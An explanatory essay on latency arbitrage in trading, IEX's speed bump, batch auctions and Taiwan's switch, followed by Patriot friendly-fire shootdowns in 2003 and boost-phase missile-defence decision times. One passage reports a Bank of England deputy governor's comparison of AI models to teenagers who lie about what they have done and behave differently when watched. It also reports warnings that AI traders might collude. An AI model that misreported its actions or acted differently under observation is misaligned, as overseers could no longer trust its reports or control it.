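Market makers post quotes, which are standing offers to buy and to sell, and make their money from the spread, the small gap between the two prices. The same share can trade in many places (in 2021 the United States had 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues), and many products follow the same index. When a price changes in one place, related quotes elsewhere are stale until the firms that posted them update them.

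Suppose a market maker near New York is offering 1,000 shares of a fund that tracks the S&P 500, at $100 each. The price of the E-mini jumps in Chicago, so a share of the fund is now worth $100.05. Anyone who buys all 1,000 shares at the old price gains $50 at the market maker's expense. The market maker's computer sends a cancellation, while computers at several other firms send orders to buy. The exchange processes these messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. If a buyer's message comes first, that buyer gets all the shares, and a rival a few millionths of a second behind gets nothing. Traders call this sniping, and economists call it latency arbitrage.

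Market makers usually lose these races even if their equipment is as good as everyone else's. As Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021) explain in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, if N equally fast firms see the same news, one of them is trying to cancel the quote and the other N − 1 are trying to snipe it. Chance decides whose message arrives first, so

chance that the market maker loses = (N − 1) / N

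With five firms, that is 80%. Market makers cover these losses by charging a wider spread, which everyone who trades with them pays.

### Why neither firm slows down first

Suppose two firms, A and B, compete for stale quotes worth $10 million a year. They split the money evenly if they are equally fast, but otherwise the faster firm takes all of it. The fastest equipment costs $3 million a year. The table shows each firm's yearly profit in millions of dollars.

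| | B stays slow | B pays for speed |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays slow** | A: 5, B: 5 | A: 0, B: 7 |
| **A pays for speed** | A: 7, B: 0 | A: 2, B: 2 |

If B stays slow, A earns $7 million by paying for speed and $5 million by staying slow. If B pays for speed, A earns $2 million by paying too and nothing by staying slow. A therefore earns more by paying in either case, and so does B. Both firms end up with $2 million, although each would have earned $5 million if both had stayed slow. With a prize of P and equipment that costs c, this happens whenever c is less than half of P.

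The two firms could agree to stay slow, but either would gain $2 million by breaking the agreement, and a third firm could buy the equipment and take the whole prize. AI companies considering a pause in training face a similar choice.

Investors lose the same $10 million in all four cases, because market makers pass their losses on to them. If the two firms agreed to stay slow, they would save the price of the equipment, but no one else would benefit. To help investors, an exchange or a regulator would have to reduce the amount that firms compete for.

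### Faster races for the same prize

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) examines the profit available from price gaps between the E-mini and the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500. The two prices move almost perfectly together over an hour, but their movements over a millisecond are nearly unrelated because news of a change in one market takes time to reach the other. Traders took 97 milliseconds to close a typical gap in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. During that period, one company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between Chicago and New York, which cut the round-trip time from 16 milliseconds to 13.

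The typical profit from a gap stayed at about 0.08 index points, or $4 per E-mini contract, throughout those years, even though competition normally reduces such profits. Gaps became rarer only when markets were calm. Firms had to be more than ten times faster to earn the same money. Budish and colleagues estimated that the gaps between this one pair of products were worth about $75 million a year.

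Going from one pair to the whole market is hard because ordinary market data shows who won a race but not who lost. Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”*, solved this by also using failed messages. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), where two of the three worked, can legally demand records from exchanges. It obtained about 2.2 billion messages, covering everything traders sent to the London Stock Exchange about the 350 largest companies, and every reply, over 43 trading days in 2015. The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to take or cancel quotes in the same stock at the same price and nearly the same moment, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

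The study found an average of 537 races a day in the shares of each of the 100 largest companies. That is about one a minute for each company, and nearly two every second across all 100. The winner most commonly beat the next firm by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). At that speed, the exchange's own equipment can affect who wins. In about 4% of races, the exchange processed the winner's message first although it had arrived second. Races accounted for about 22% of trading in these companies' shares. Six firms accounted for 82% of the wins and 87% of the losses, so they were mostly racing one another.

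The average race was worth only about £2. The races cost about half a basis point when spread over all other trading, or 50p on a £10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues say that ordinary households saving for retirement need not worry about this. The cost adds up for large investors, and the researchers calculate that eliminating the races would reduce the cost of trading by 17%. They estimate that the races are worth about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets. The global figure is much less certain because it is extrapolated from nine weeks of trading on one exchange, and their alternative assumptions give figures from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. Another reason for caution is that Budish had already proposed a remedy for the problem he was testing, but the failed messages are direct evidence that the races happen.

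### A delay of 350 microseconds

An exchange called IEX tried to protect investors by holding every incoming and outgoing order for 350 microseconds, while reading prices from other exchanges without that delay. Many of its customers leave orders whose price follows the best prices elsewhere, and the delay gives IEX's computer time to update them. For example, suppose a sniper's order would have reached the old price 100 microseconds before IEX could change it. With the delay, the order arrives 250 microseconds after the change, too late to trade at the old price.

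The delay gives less protection to market makers who post ordinary quotes, because it holds up their cancellations for just as long as the snipers' orders. IEX has since proposed to deal with this problem in options trading, where the delay would support an optional setting meant to protect market makers, according to a 2025 SEC order.

A delay can therefore change who wins a race that the fastest firm would otherwise win by 5 or 10 microseconds. It gives people no time at all. Somebody who only has to press a button when a light comes on needs about a quarter of a second, or 250,000 microseconds:

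250,000 ÷ 350 ≈ 714

IEX's delay would have to be about 700 times as long to allow for the simplest human reaction, and about 86,000 times as long if people need 30 seconds to understand a problem and decide what to do.

Even this delay led three competitors, Nasdaq, the New York Stock Exchange and BATS, to vigorously oppose IEX's application to become a stock exchange. Nasdaq suggested that approval could end in court (Fortune, 2016). The SEC received 474 comments before it approved the application in June 2016.

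The SEC's reasoning would not help an exchange that wanted a longer delay. American trading venues have to honour the best price on another exchange only if traders can reach it immediately. The law firm Katten's summary, *SEC Approves IEX as a National Securities Exchange*, explains that the agency's staff accepted delays of up to a millisecond because orders already take that long to travel between trading centres. A person would need a delay at least 250 times longer to react. Other venues might then be free to ignore the exchange's prices, and it would lose much of its business.

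### Auctions instead of races

Budish and colleagues proposed a more thorough remedy, frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for a short time, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price, instead of matching each order as it arrives. If news arrived early in the interval, a market maker would have time to cancel a stale quote. If the quote were still there at the end, the snipers would have to compete for it on price. In the earlier example, several firms bidding for the same fund shares would push the price towards $100.05, so the market maker would lose very little.

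Being slightly faster would help only if news arrived just before the auction, when a fast firm still had time to act and a slow one did not:

share of the time when speed matters = speed advantage ÷ length of the interval

If exchanges held batch auctions every tenth of a second, a firm with a 10-microsecond advantage would benefit from it in only one ten-thousandth of each interval, so expensive equipment would hardly be worth buying. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish and colleagues added that batching should put more offers in the order book and so make small flash crashes less likely. *Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks* makes a similar argument about crashes, but notes that exchanges have not adopted the idea and calls for experiments to find out why.

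A tenth of a second is less than half of a person's reaction time. Like IEX's delay, these auctions are meant to improve competition between machines. Auctions held minutes apart might give people time to investigate an odd price, but market makers would have to commit to their offers for that long and would probably charge more for the risk.

Exchanges earn fees on trading volume, which gives them their own reason to avoid auctions. If races make up a fifth of trading, an exchange that ends them may lose a lot of revenue. In March 2021 the American exchange company Cboe won approval to run batch auctions on BYX, one of its smaller exchanges, but it planned to keep continuous trading there too. A regulator could avoid this problem by making all exchanges change together. However, the two products Budish and colleagues studied fall under different regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, and the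 rule would not cover foreign markets.

### Taiwan gives up its auctions

Taiwan's stock exchange used batch auctions for years and then abandoned them. Between 2010 and 2014 it shortened the time between auctions from 25 seconds to 5, in four steps. *Call auction frequency and market quality* (Twu and Wang, 2018) found that the market worked better overall after these reductions. On 23 March 2020 the exchange began matching orders continuously, as almost every other large exchange already did. It said this would make trading more efficient and give traders more information before they traded (Taipei Times, 2020).

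Indriawan and colleagues compared the 100 largest Taiwanese stocks with similar stocks in South Korea, before and after the change. Their main analysis excluded the months around the start of the pandemic. Market makers' losses to faster or better-informed traders rose by 36.4% relative to Korea. Their other costs and profits fell, which offset part of this, but the spread investors actually paid still rose by 5.1%. The increase came from heavily traded stocks, while in less traded ones the two effects cancelled out. Trading volume also grew, which the researchers think was probably due to sniping. Higher volume would increase the exchange's revenue even though its customers were paying more.

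Citadel Securities, a large market maker that profits from continuous trading, reached the opposite conclusion in *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022). It found that the number of shares on offer at the five best prices more than doubled, and that volatility fell by 18% compared with Hong Kong. It estimated that investors were saving between 550 million and 1.36 billion Taiwan dollars a year.

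Citadel Securities' volatility figure is a little too high. Taiwan's volatility fell by about 5.5% while Hong Kong's rose by 12.5%, and the company added the two percentages to get about 18%. Dividing Taiwan's ratio of new to old volatility by Hong Kong's gives a relative fall of about 16%. More importantly, the company used short-term price movements as a substitute for measuring spreads directly, whereas Indriawan and colleagues estimated spreads from the best offers left over after each auction. Their evidence on costs is therefore better, though it is also approximate because an auction has no ordinary spread. Citadel Securities may still be right that more shares were available at slightly worse prices, which helps investors with large orders.

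Both studies suggest that the auctions had cost investors little, if anything. The savings the company claims, calculated from its own figures for volume and share prices, come to only 8 to 20 Taiwan dollars on a trade of one million. Taiwan's exchange gave up its auctions even though staying slower would apparently have done investors little harm.

### What investors gain from speed

There is a good case for fast trading. A market maker who can change a quote quickly takes less risk in posting it, so can offer a narrower spread. Aquilina and colleagues accept that trading became much cheaper when computers replaced people on trading floors. Indriawan and colleagues cite later evidence that spreads fell by 2% in Sweden when an exchange let market makers use faster connections, and by about 10% in Japan after an exchange upgraded its system.

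But speed also helps snipers. Shkilko and Sokolov found that while rain disrupts the wireless links that traders use between American markets, some of the fastest traders lose their advantage and spreads fall by 2.6%. The effect of extra speed therefore depends on who gets it. The upgrade in Sweden helped market makers manage their holdings, but the wireless links helped other firms reach stale quotes first.

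The timing of the savings also weakens the case for even faster trading. According to Aquilina and colleagues, most of the fall in costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, when firms were still competing over milliseconds or longer. Investors could probably keep nearly all of those savings if exchanges stopped rewarding firms for being 10 microseconds faster.

### Regulators and AI agents

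AI agents that reason in text take seconds to decide, so they cannot win these races. Regulators are more worried that many agents at different firms will make the same decision at about the same time. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reported that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in 2024 that AI traders might collude or worsen market shocks, and that heads of trading would be responsible if they did. In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no risk to the whole financial system from AI in markets at that point, according to Les Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

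By the following summer the Bank sounded more worried. Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, told central bankers in Portugal that officials had to keep the next surprise in technology from becoming a test of financial stability (*Agents of change*, Breeden, 2026). According to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*, she said that existing rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind, and that keeping a human in the loop for everything such agents do was "unlikely to be realistic". She also compared AI models to teenagers, who lie about what they have done and behave differently when someone is watching. If the comparison is right, checking an agent's own account of its trades may reveal little.

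Most financial firms have not given agents that much freedom yet. In a survey that the Bank and the FCA published in October 2026, 80% of the firms that completed the full survey used agents to support decisions that people still controlled (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). On another question, 46% said they had agents that could act within set restrictions and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, but only 2% had given any agent broad autonomy. The figures count firms across the financial sector, so they do not show how much trading is done by agents.

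The Financial Policy Committee said in November 2026 that agents still had a limited role in the functions the financial system depends on most. But it warned that widespread use could make deposits and investments move faster, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond. This could happen even if every agent did what its owner wanted. An agent that moves a customer's savings at the first sign of trouble helps that customer, but if a million customers had one, a bank could run out of cash. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) added that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them.

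The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, has published 12 practices for using AI responsibly, including management oversight and testing. These may help a firm control its own agents, but a firm that makes its agents wait still loses out if other firms' agents sell first. The Bank of England is therefore also looking at measures for the whole market, working with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. They are studying whether agents follow one another and whether officials need trading halts or an emergency "kill switch" in case faulty AI models cause a crash, according to now Finance's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤*. One project, called Logos, puts AI agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. A switch that stopped every firm at once would not put cautious firms at a disadvantage, although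 trading could continue in any country that did not take part.

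## Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003

The Patriot has been the US Army's main defence against aircraft and shorter-range missiles since the 1980s. The Army built it so that it could fire without human approval, because an incoming missile can leave too little time for a person to decide. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries stopped Iraqi missiles but also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In a third incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar.

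### How a battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, several missile launchers and a control van in which two soldiers run the engagement. When the radar detects an object, which operators call a track, the computer follows its movement and classifies it by its flight path and other features, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile (which follows an arc to its target) or an anti-radiation missile (which homes in on radar signals). In a process called IFF, for "identification friend or foe", the battery also sends a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The van reports to a battalion headquarters, which coordinates several batteries, and the Air Force controls permission to fire.

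John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the operator has to approve each engagement in semi-automatic mode but only supervises and can intervene in automatic mode. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

Engineers adapted the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft fly and mistakes are far more likely. When the Army introduced the Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. But crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and their apparent success persuaded the Army to rely on it. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes switching to automatic mode as trading control to the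 computer rather than sharing it. After the switch, operators can do little to influence an engagement except stop it.

The case for automatic fire rests on short flight times. Postol's *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* reproduces an Army slide from the 2003 war. An al-Hussein, Iraq's longer-range version of the Scud, took about six or seven minutes from launch to impact, and a short-range al-Samoud took only three or four. On the slide's timeline for the al-Samoud, the missile takes about 40 seconds to rise above the horizon and appear on the data network. Getting a good track takes another 20 seconds, staff take 40 to assess it and issue a warning, and pagers take 30 to go off, for a total of more than two minutes. Troops got 30 to 45 seconds' warning. The slide concerns warning soldiers to take cover, but a Patriot crew works within the same few minutes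 and has to intercept the missile well before it lands.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The aircraft had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's inquiry.

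The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The computer had mistaken the Tornado for one because of the way it was descending. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

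*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the US Army's programme for fitting equipment to soldiers, gives the decision time as less than ten seconds. The British figure is probably more accurate, because the RAF's inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses. According to the British account, the crew launched the missile themselves, so human approval did not protect the Tornado.

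The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and a crew that hesitates over a real anti-radiation missile may lose its radar or be killed.

The crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They also had no data link to show them what other units could see. Their computer identified anti-radiation missiles using very broad criteria, based on many models from around the world. The inquiry concluded that much narrower criteria, based on the known threat from Iraq, would have been better.

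### The F-16 and the F/A-18

On 24 March another Patriot crew took cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left their radar and launchers on automatic, according to StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003). The radar began tracking an American F-16 that was looking for Iraqi air defences. The pilot damaged the radar with an anti-radiation missile, but nobody was hurt. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* adds that the Patriot had mistaken the F-16 for an enemy. The crew is supposed to supervise the system in automatic mode and intervene if necessary, but these soldiers could not do so while sheltering from mortar fire.

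After the loss of the Tornado, some units tried to slow the Patriot down by leaving the computer on automatic but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a second look before each engagement. This was a default to stop, a rule that activity ceases unless a person or a working control confirms that it may continue. However, crews gave that confirmation with the same command they used to prepare a launcher.

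On 2 April two F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier past Karbala, in central Iraq. Lieutenant Nathan White was piloting one of them. UPI (2003) reported that White, in his last email home, had described avoiding American Patriots as one of his main concerns.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. A Patriot battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, operators at a second battery, closer to the front, also mistook it for a missile and thought the missile was heading for them. Operators at all three places grew more confident because the others agreed with them.

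According to Hawley, the officer in charge of the command centre then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only wanted to prepare, but either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. The system fired when a launcher became ready. Central Command found that the centre had ordered the launch of two missiles, and Hawley's account explains how it could have done so unintentionally.

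There was no Iraqi missile, and investigators later attributed the track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. But the newer type of Patriot interceptor uses its own seeker to find its target as it gets close, and this one found the F/A-18. In interviews cited by NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a rewritten news report, White's father said that his son saw the launches and tried to get away, but the missiles struck in under ten seconds.

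### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

American Patriots made 11 engagements during the invasion, nine against Iraqi missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The Army Research Laboratory therefore put the rate of fratricide, the military's term for killing one's own side, at 18% of engagements. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, nevertheless judged the Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". It counted eight of the nine interceptions as definite successes and the ninth as probable. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths.

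These verdicts are compatible because coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (individual flights) in the same month, more than 4,000 for every Iraqi missile the Patriots engaged. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, a small error rate produces a large share of mistaken engagements:

share of engagements that are mistakes = friendly aircraft engaged ÷ (friendly aircraft engaged + real missiles engaged)

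The Patriots shot down only one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties, but because they shot down just nine real missiles, friendly aircraft made up 2 of their 11 shootdowns, or 18%. To keep that share below 1%, they could have shot down no more than about one friendly aircraft per 450,000 sorties. These rates are rough, since many flights never came within range of a Patriot and others passed several. In a war with hundreds of incoming missiles and few friendly aircraft, the same error rate would have led to a much smaller share.

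The board identified three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The air-defence systems shared too little information, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. The Patriot's largely automatic operation, displays and software suited a heavy missile attack but not the war in Iraq, and the board wanted operators to have more control.

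### Why the crews did not overrule the computer

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who led the Army's air-defence branch, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent months reading the investigators' reports, interviewing staff and watching crews train. They concluded that the crews had mostly done what the Army had taught them.

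The Patriot crews were short of the independent information and experience they needed to overrule the computer. Their screens showed the computer's conclusions as symbols, and their links to other units were weak. After the 1991 war, the Army had reduced crews' training and experience even as the system became more complicated. Soldiers practised set drills but had little practice with ambiguous cases. Tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the Army did not train crews for this. According to an Army briefing described by Government Executive, some of the skills needed to track aircraft had also faded because officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years.

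Hawley concluded that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is, in effect, fully automated. The Pentagon required human control over such weapons but had never clearly defined it. In Hawley's experience, officials were satisfied with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

The team recommended that the Army reconsider the automation, the operators' roles and the chain of command, so that soldiers really made the decision to fire. The team also recommended developing more expert crews, which would take harder practice and more time in the job.

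Hawley had reasons to see the shootdowns this way. He had argued against automatic mode for years, and he recalls an Army investigator telling him that his 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened. He did not publish a version of it until 2005, so outsiders cannot easily check how specific the original predictions were. But the Army's board of inquiry also criticised the emphasis on drills, and called the Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

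### Faulty equipment, false targets and broken procedures

Other explanations blame particular faults. Central Command attributed the loss of the Tornado to a failure of the aircraft's IFF equipment, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF's inquiry agreed that an encrypted reply would have prevented the engagement. It thought the equipment had probably lost power, a failure that might not trigger a cockpit warning. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF. The inquiry counted this as a contributing factor, but the codes would probably have made no difference if the Tornado's equipment had no power.

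In 41,000 sorties, some IFF equipment was bound to fail. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), a master's thesis at MIT, analysed how the aircraft, the battery and their headquarters worked together, not only which part broke. One of its requirements is a second way to identify aircraft when the main one fails, which the isolated Patriot crew did not have. IFF failure is also a poor explanation for the loss of the F/A-18, since the battery fired at a missile that did not exist.

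Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, proposed a cause for such false tracks. A radar works out how far away an object is from the time its pulse takes to go out and come back. If two Patriot radars are operating in the same way near each other, one may pick up the other's pulse after it has bounced off an aircraft, and treat it as a late echo of its own:

error in distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

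A delay of a tenth of a millisecond puts a "ghost" 15 km beyond the real aircraft. Because the ghost lies in the same direction but farther away, it also appears higher. An aircraft 40 km away and 8 km high would produce a ghost 55 km away and about 11 km high. Postol calculated that, for certain positions of the aircraft and radars, the ghost's height, speed and rate of descent would closely match a ballistic missile's.

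Postol describes this explanation as an informed guess in his title, and he had to estimate where the batteries were. His explanation fits the later finding of electromagnetic interference, though other kinds of interference could also have caused the false track. If Postol is right, the second battery's report on 2 April was poor confirmation of the first, because the error came from having two radars near each other. False tracks do not explain the Tornado shootdown, because the radar tracked that aircraft correctly and the computer misclassified it.

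According to the rewritten news report, Central Command also found that "proper procedures for obtaining launch status were violated" before the F/A-18 was shot down, but it gave no details. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer at the command centre for failing to abort the missiles. Hawley thought this unfair, because the evidence was much clearer afterwards than it had been at the time. Central Command decided not to discipline anyone. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed their rules, but the RAF's inquiry found those rules too weak to protect friendly aircraft. It also found that the Tornado had kept to the published speed and height for its return, although an early press report had placed it outside the safe zone.

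Each of these faults helps explain how one of the errors began, but Hawley's argument better explains why nobody caught either error in time. It is also more useful for preventing future accidents because it applies to equipment that has not failed yet.

### What the Army changed, and what lasted

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each shot. This restored human review, but ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for anyone to obtain approval, and Hawley thinks the decision effectively removed the Patriot from combat. Iraq fired no more missiles that the batteries needed to stop. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

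Soon after the invasion, the Army's centre for studying lessons from combat advised crews to operate the Patriot manually, not on automatic, and advised against letting batteries operate alone. The Army later gave battalion headquarters satellite radios and improved the software that identifies objects and matches tracks from different sensors (U.S. Army, *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*, 2004). In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command called for a check of every aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

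The Army also replaced the improvised use of standby with a control called Weapon Safe. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) explains that operators using it must consent explicitly to each engagement. This is a better way to keep the system from firing by default, because an officer can prepare for an attack without giving an order that also lets the computer fire.

Training improved less. Instructors added cases like those of 2003 and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But when the Army tested new software and a larger command team in 2006, crews still shot down simulated friendly aircraft far too often. Hawley's team and the Army's air-defence school then showed that more demanding practice worked. Units became able to buy the extra equipment for it, but the Army changed little about how it taught. In 2017 Hawley reported that courses were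 not much longer, that soldiers still changed jobs before they became proficient, and that the old errors returned whenever a test departed from its script.

Most of this evidence comes from Hawley, who had recommended the training. But J. Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's head of operational testing, also said after a later test that operating the Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. The Army apparently found it easier to add a control that requires a person's consent than to prepare that person to withhold it.

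### Friendly fire since 2024

Human control has not prevented more recent mistakes. In December 2024 the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg fired missiles at two of the Navy's own F/A-18s over the Red Sea within about a minute. It hit one, whose crew ejected, and missed the other. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators found the captain had "low situational awareness" and that the team in the ship's command centre could not help him regain it.

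The circumstances were similar to those of 2003. Houthi forces in Yemen had just attacked the ships with drones and cruise missiles, earlier than the crew expected (TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*). The cruiser's identification systems reportedly broke down 11 times a day on average, and a radar aircraft that might have provided a second check was also having problems (Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*). Janes reported that the Navy also blamed a lack of joint training between the cruiser and the rest of its group, and a crew that did not challenge mistakes forcefully enough.

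During the war with Iran, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait in March 2026. All six crew members survived. U.S. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defences. Later reports suggested that a single Kuwaiti fighter pilot, rather than a missile battery, had probably shot down all three, according to Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait*. On 4 December another American aircraft mistakenly targeted an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz and forced its pilot to eject, according to preliminary findings reported in Abraham's *Iran war* (2026).

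These cases suggest that requiring human approval achieves little when the person approving has poor information about the airspace. They cannot show whether people or computers make more mistakes, because they leave out the occasions when either correctly held fire.

### More time for aircraft than for missiles

An aircraft flying at 85% of the speed of sound covers about 15 km a minute, so one 60 km away needs about four minutes to reach a battery. In that time, staff can try to reach the pilot by radio, compare the track with flight plans or ask what other radars show. An al-Samoud missile flies for four minutes or less, and the crew cannot see it for the first part of its flight. Air Force approval for each shot is therefore practical against most aircraft but seldom against ballistic missiles. Hawley criticizes automatic mode but accepts that crews may need it when many missiles arrive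 at once, because operators could not approve each shot quickly enough.

A rule that required human approval to fire at aircraft but allowed automatic fire at missiles would not, by itself, have saved the Tornado or the F/A-18, because the computer had classified both as missiles. Under such a rule, that misclassification would also eliminate the extra time people would have had to correct it.

Some of the review therefore has to happen before the battery is switched on. Commanders have weeks to study which missiles the enemy owns and narrow the computer's definitions to match, as the RAF's inquiry advised. They can also keep friendly aircraft away from the batteries. The Tornado's return route was planned without considering where the Patriots were, and the Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft.

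## Shooting down missiles during launch, when there is no time for approval

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) flies for much longer than the missiles that Patriot crews faced in Iraq. One launched from North Korea would take about 40 minutes to reach Boston. But its engines burn for only the first three to five minutes, known as the boost phase. The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes and falls through the atmosphere in less than a minute. A defence that attacks during the boost phase has to fire less than a minute after its sensors confirm the launch, which leaves hardly any time for a person to approve the shot.

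Military planners are drawn to the boost phase because the missile is easiest to recognise then. The National Research Council's *Making Sense of Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012), a study for Congress, explains that the engines produce a bright plume and the missile has not yet released its warheads or any decoys. Later, in space, a light decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead, and sensors may be unable to tell them apart. A single boost-phase system could also protect a very large area, because it stops the missile near its launch site instead of its target.

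### The time budget

An interceptor has to hit the missile before the engines have given the warhead enough speed to reach its target. Sensors must first detect the launch. Computers then need a firing solution, an estimate of the missile's path that is good enough to aim at, and the interceptor needs time to get there. People can use whatever is left:

time to decide = latest useful interception − time when the firing solution is ready − interceptor's flight time

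The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) estimates these times for two North Korean missiles, the solid-fuel Hwasong-18 and the slower-burning, liquid-fuel Hwasong-15. The table shows its figures for interceptors in orbit, in seconds after launch.

| | Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) | Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors detect the launch | 30 | 45 |
| Firing solution is ready | 45 | 65 |
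| Latest useful interception | 165 | 285 |
| Engines burn out | 170 | 289 |

Against the Hwasong-18, the defence has 165 − 45 = 120 seconds for both the decision and the interceptor's flight. Against the Hwasong-15, it has 285 − 65 = 220 seconds. If the nearest interceptor needs 120 seconds to reach a Hwasong-18, it must launch as soon as the computer has a firing solution. If it needs only 90, people have 30 seconds to decide. These figures assume the defence does not protect Alaska or the northernmost cities of the other states. Protecting those cities would shorten both times by 10 seconds, and protecting Alaska would shorten them by at least 20.

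The physicists use "decision time" to mean any delay after the first estimate of the missile's path. The defence could use this time to check whether the launch is an ICBM, some other missile or a trick, and whether its own equipment is working. A computer could do much of this faster than a person, but it would still have to wait for better data because, as in Susser's example of the threatening message, some of the facts do not exist yet.

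The attacker's choice of missile largely determines how much time a defence has. North Korea cut that time from 220 seconds to 120 by adding a solid-fuel missile to its arsenal. According to *BPI Executive Summary and Findings*, an earlier American Physical Society study, from 2003, concluded that a defence against liquid-fuel ICBMs might be feasible with very fast interceptors, but that one against solid-fuel ICBMs was unlikely to be practical.

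Interceptors based on ships or drones can be too far away to stop a missile even if they fire without waiting for human approval. In the 2025 study, they had to stay out of range of North Korean air defences, so even very fast interceptors that fired immediately could not protect Boston from a Hwasong-18 launched in north-central North Korea. They might just be able to protect Los Angeles, but not if they waited 30 seconds to fire.

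### The price of thirty seconds

Interceptors in orbit can pass over any country, but they keep moving, so most are out of range at any given moment, as Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute points out in Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Space Based Interceptors*. A defence therefore needs hundreds or thousands of interceptors to be sure one is in range.

Waiting before firing increases that number. An interceptor that accelerates at ten times the force of gravity to 4 km a second travels roughly 400 km in 120 seconds. If it waits for 30 of those seconds, it travels only about 280 km, and the area it can cover shrinks by half. The American Physical Society's more detailed calculation shows a slightly larger effect:

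| Interceptors needed in orbit | No time to decide | 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Against one Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| Against ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| Against one Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Against ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

These are minimums, which assume that every interceptor works and that the attacker uses no countermeasures.

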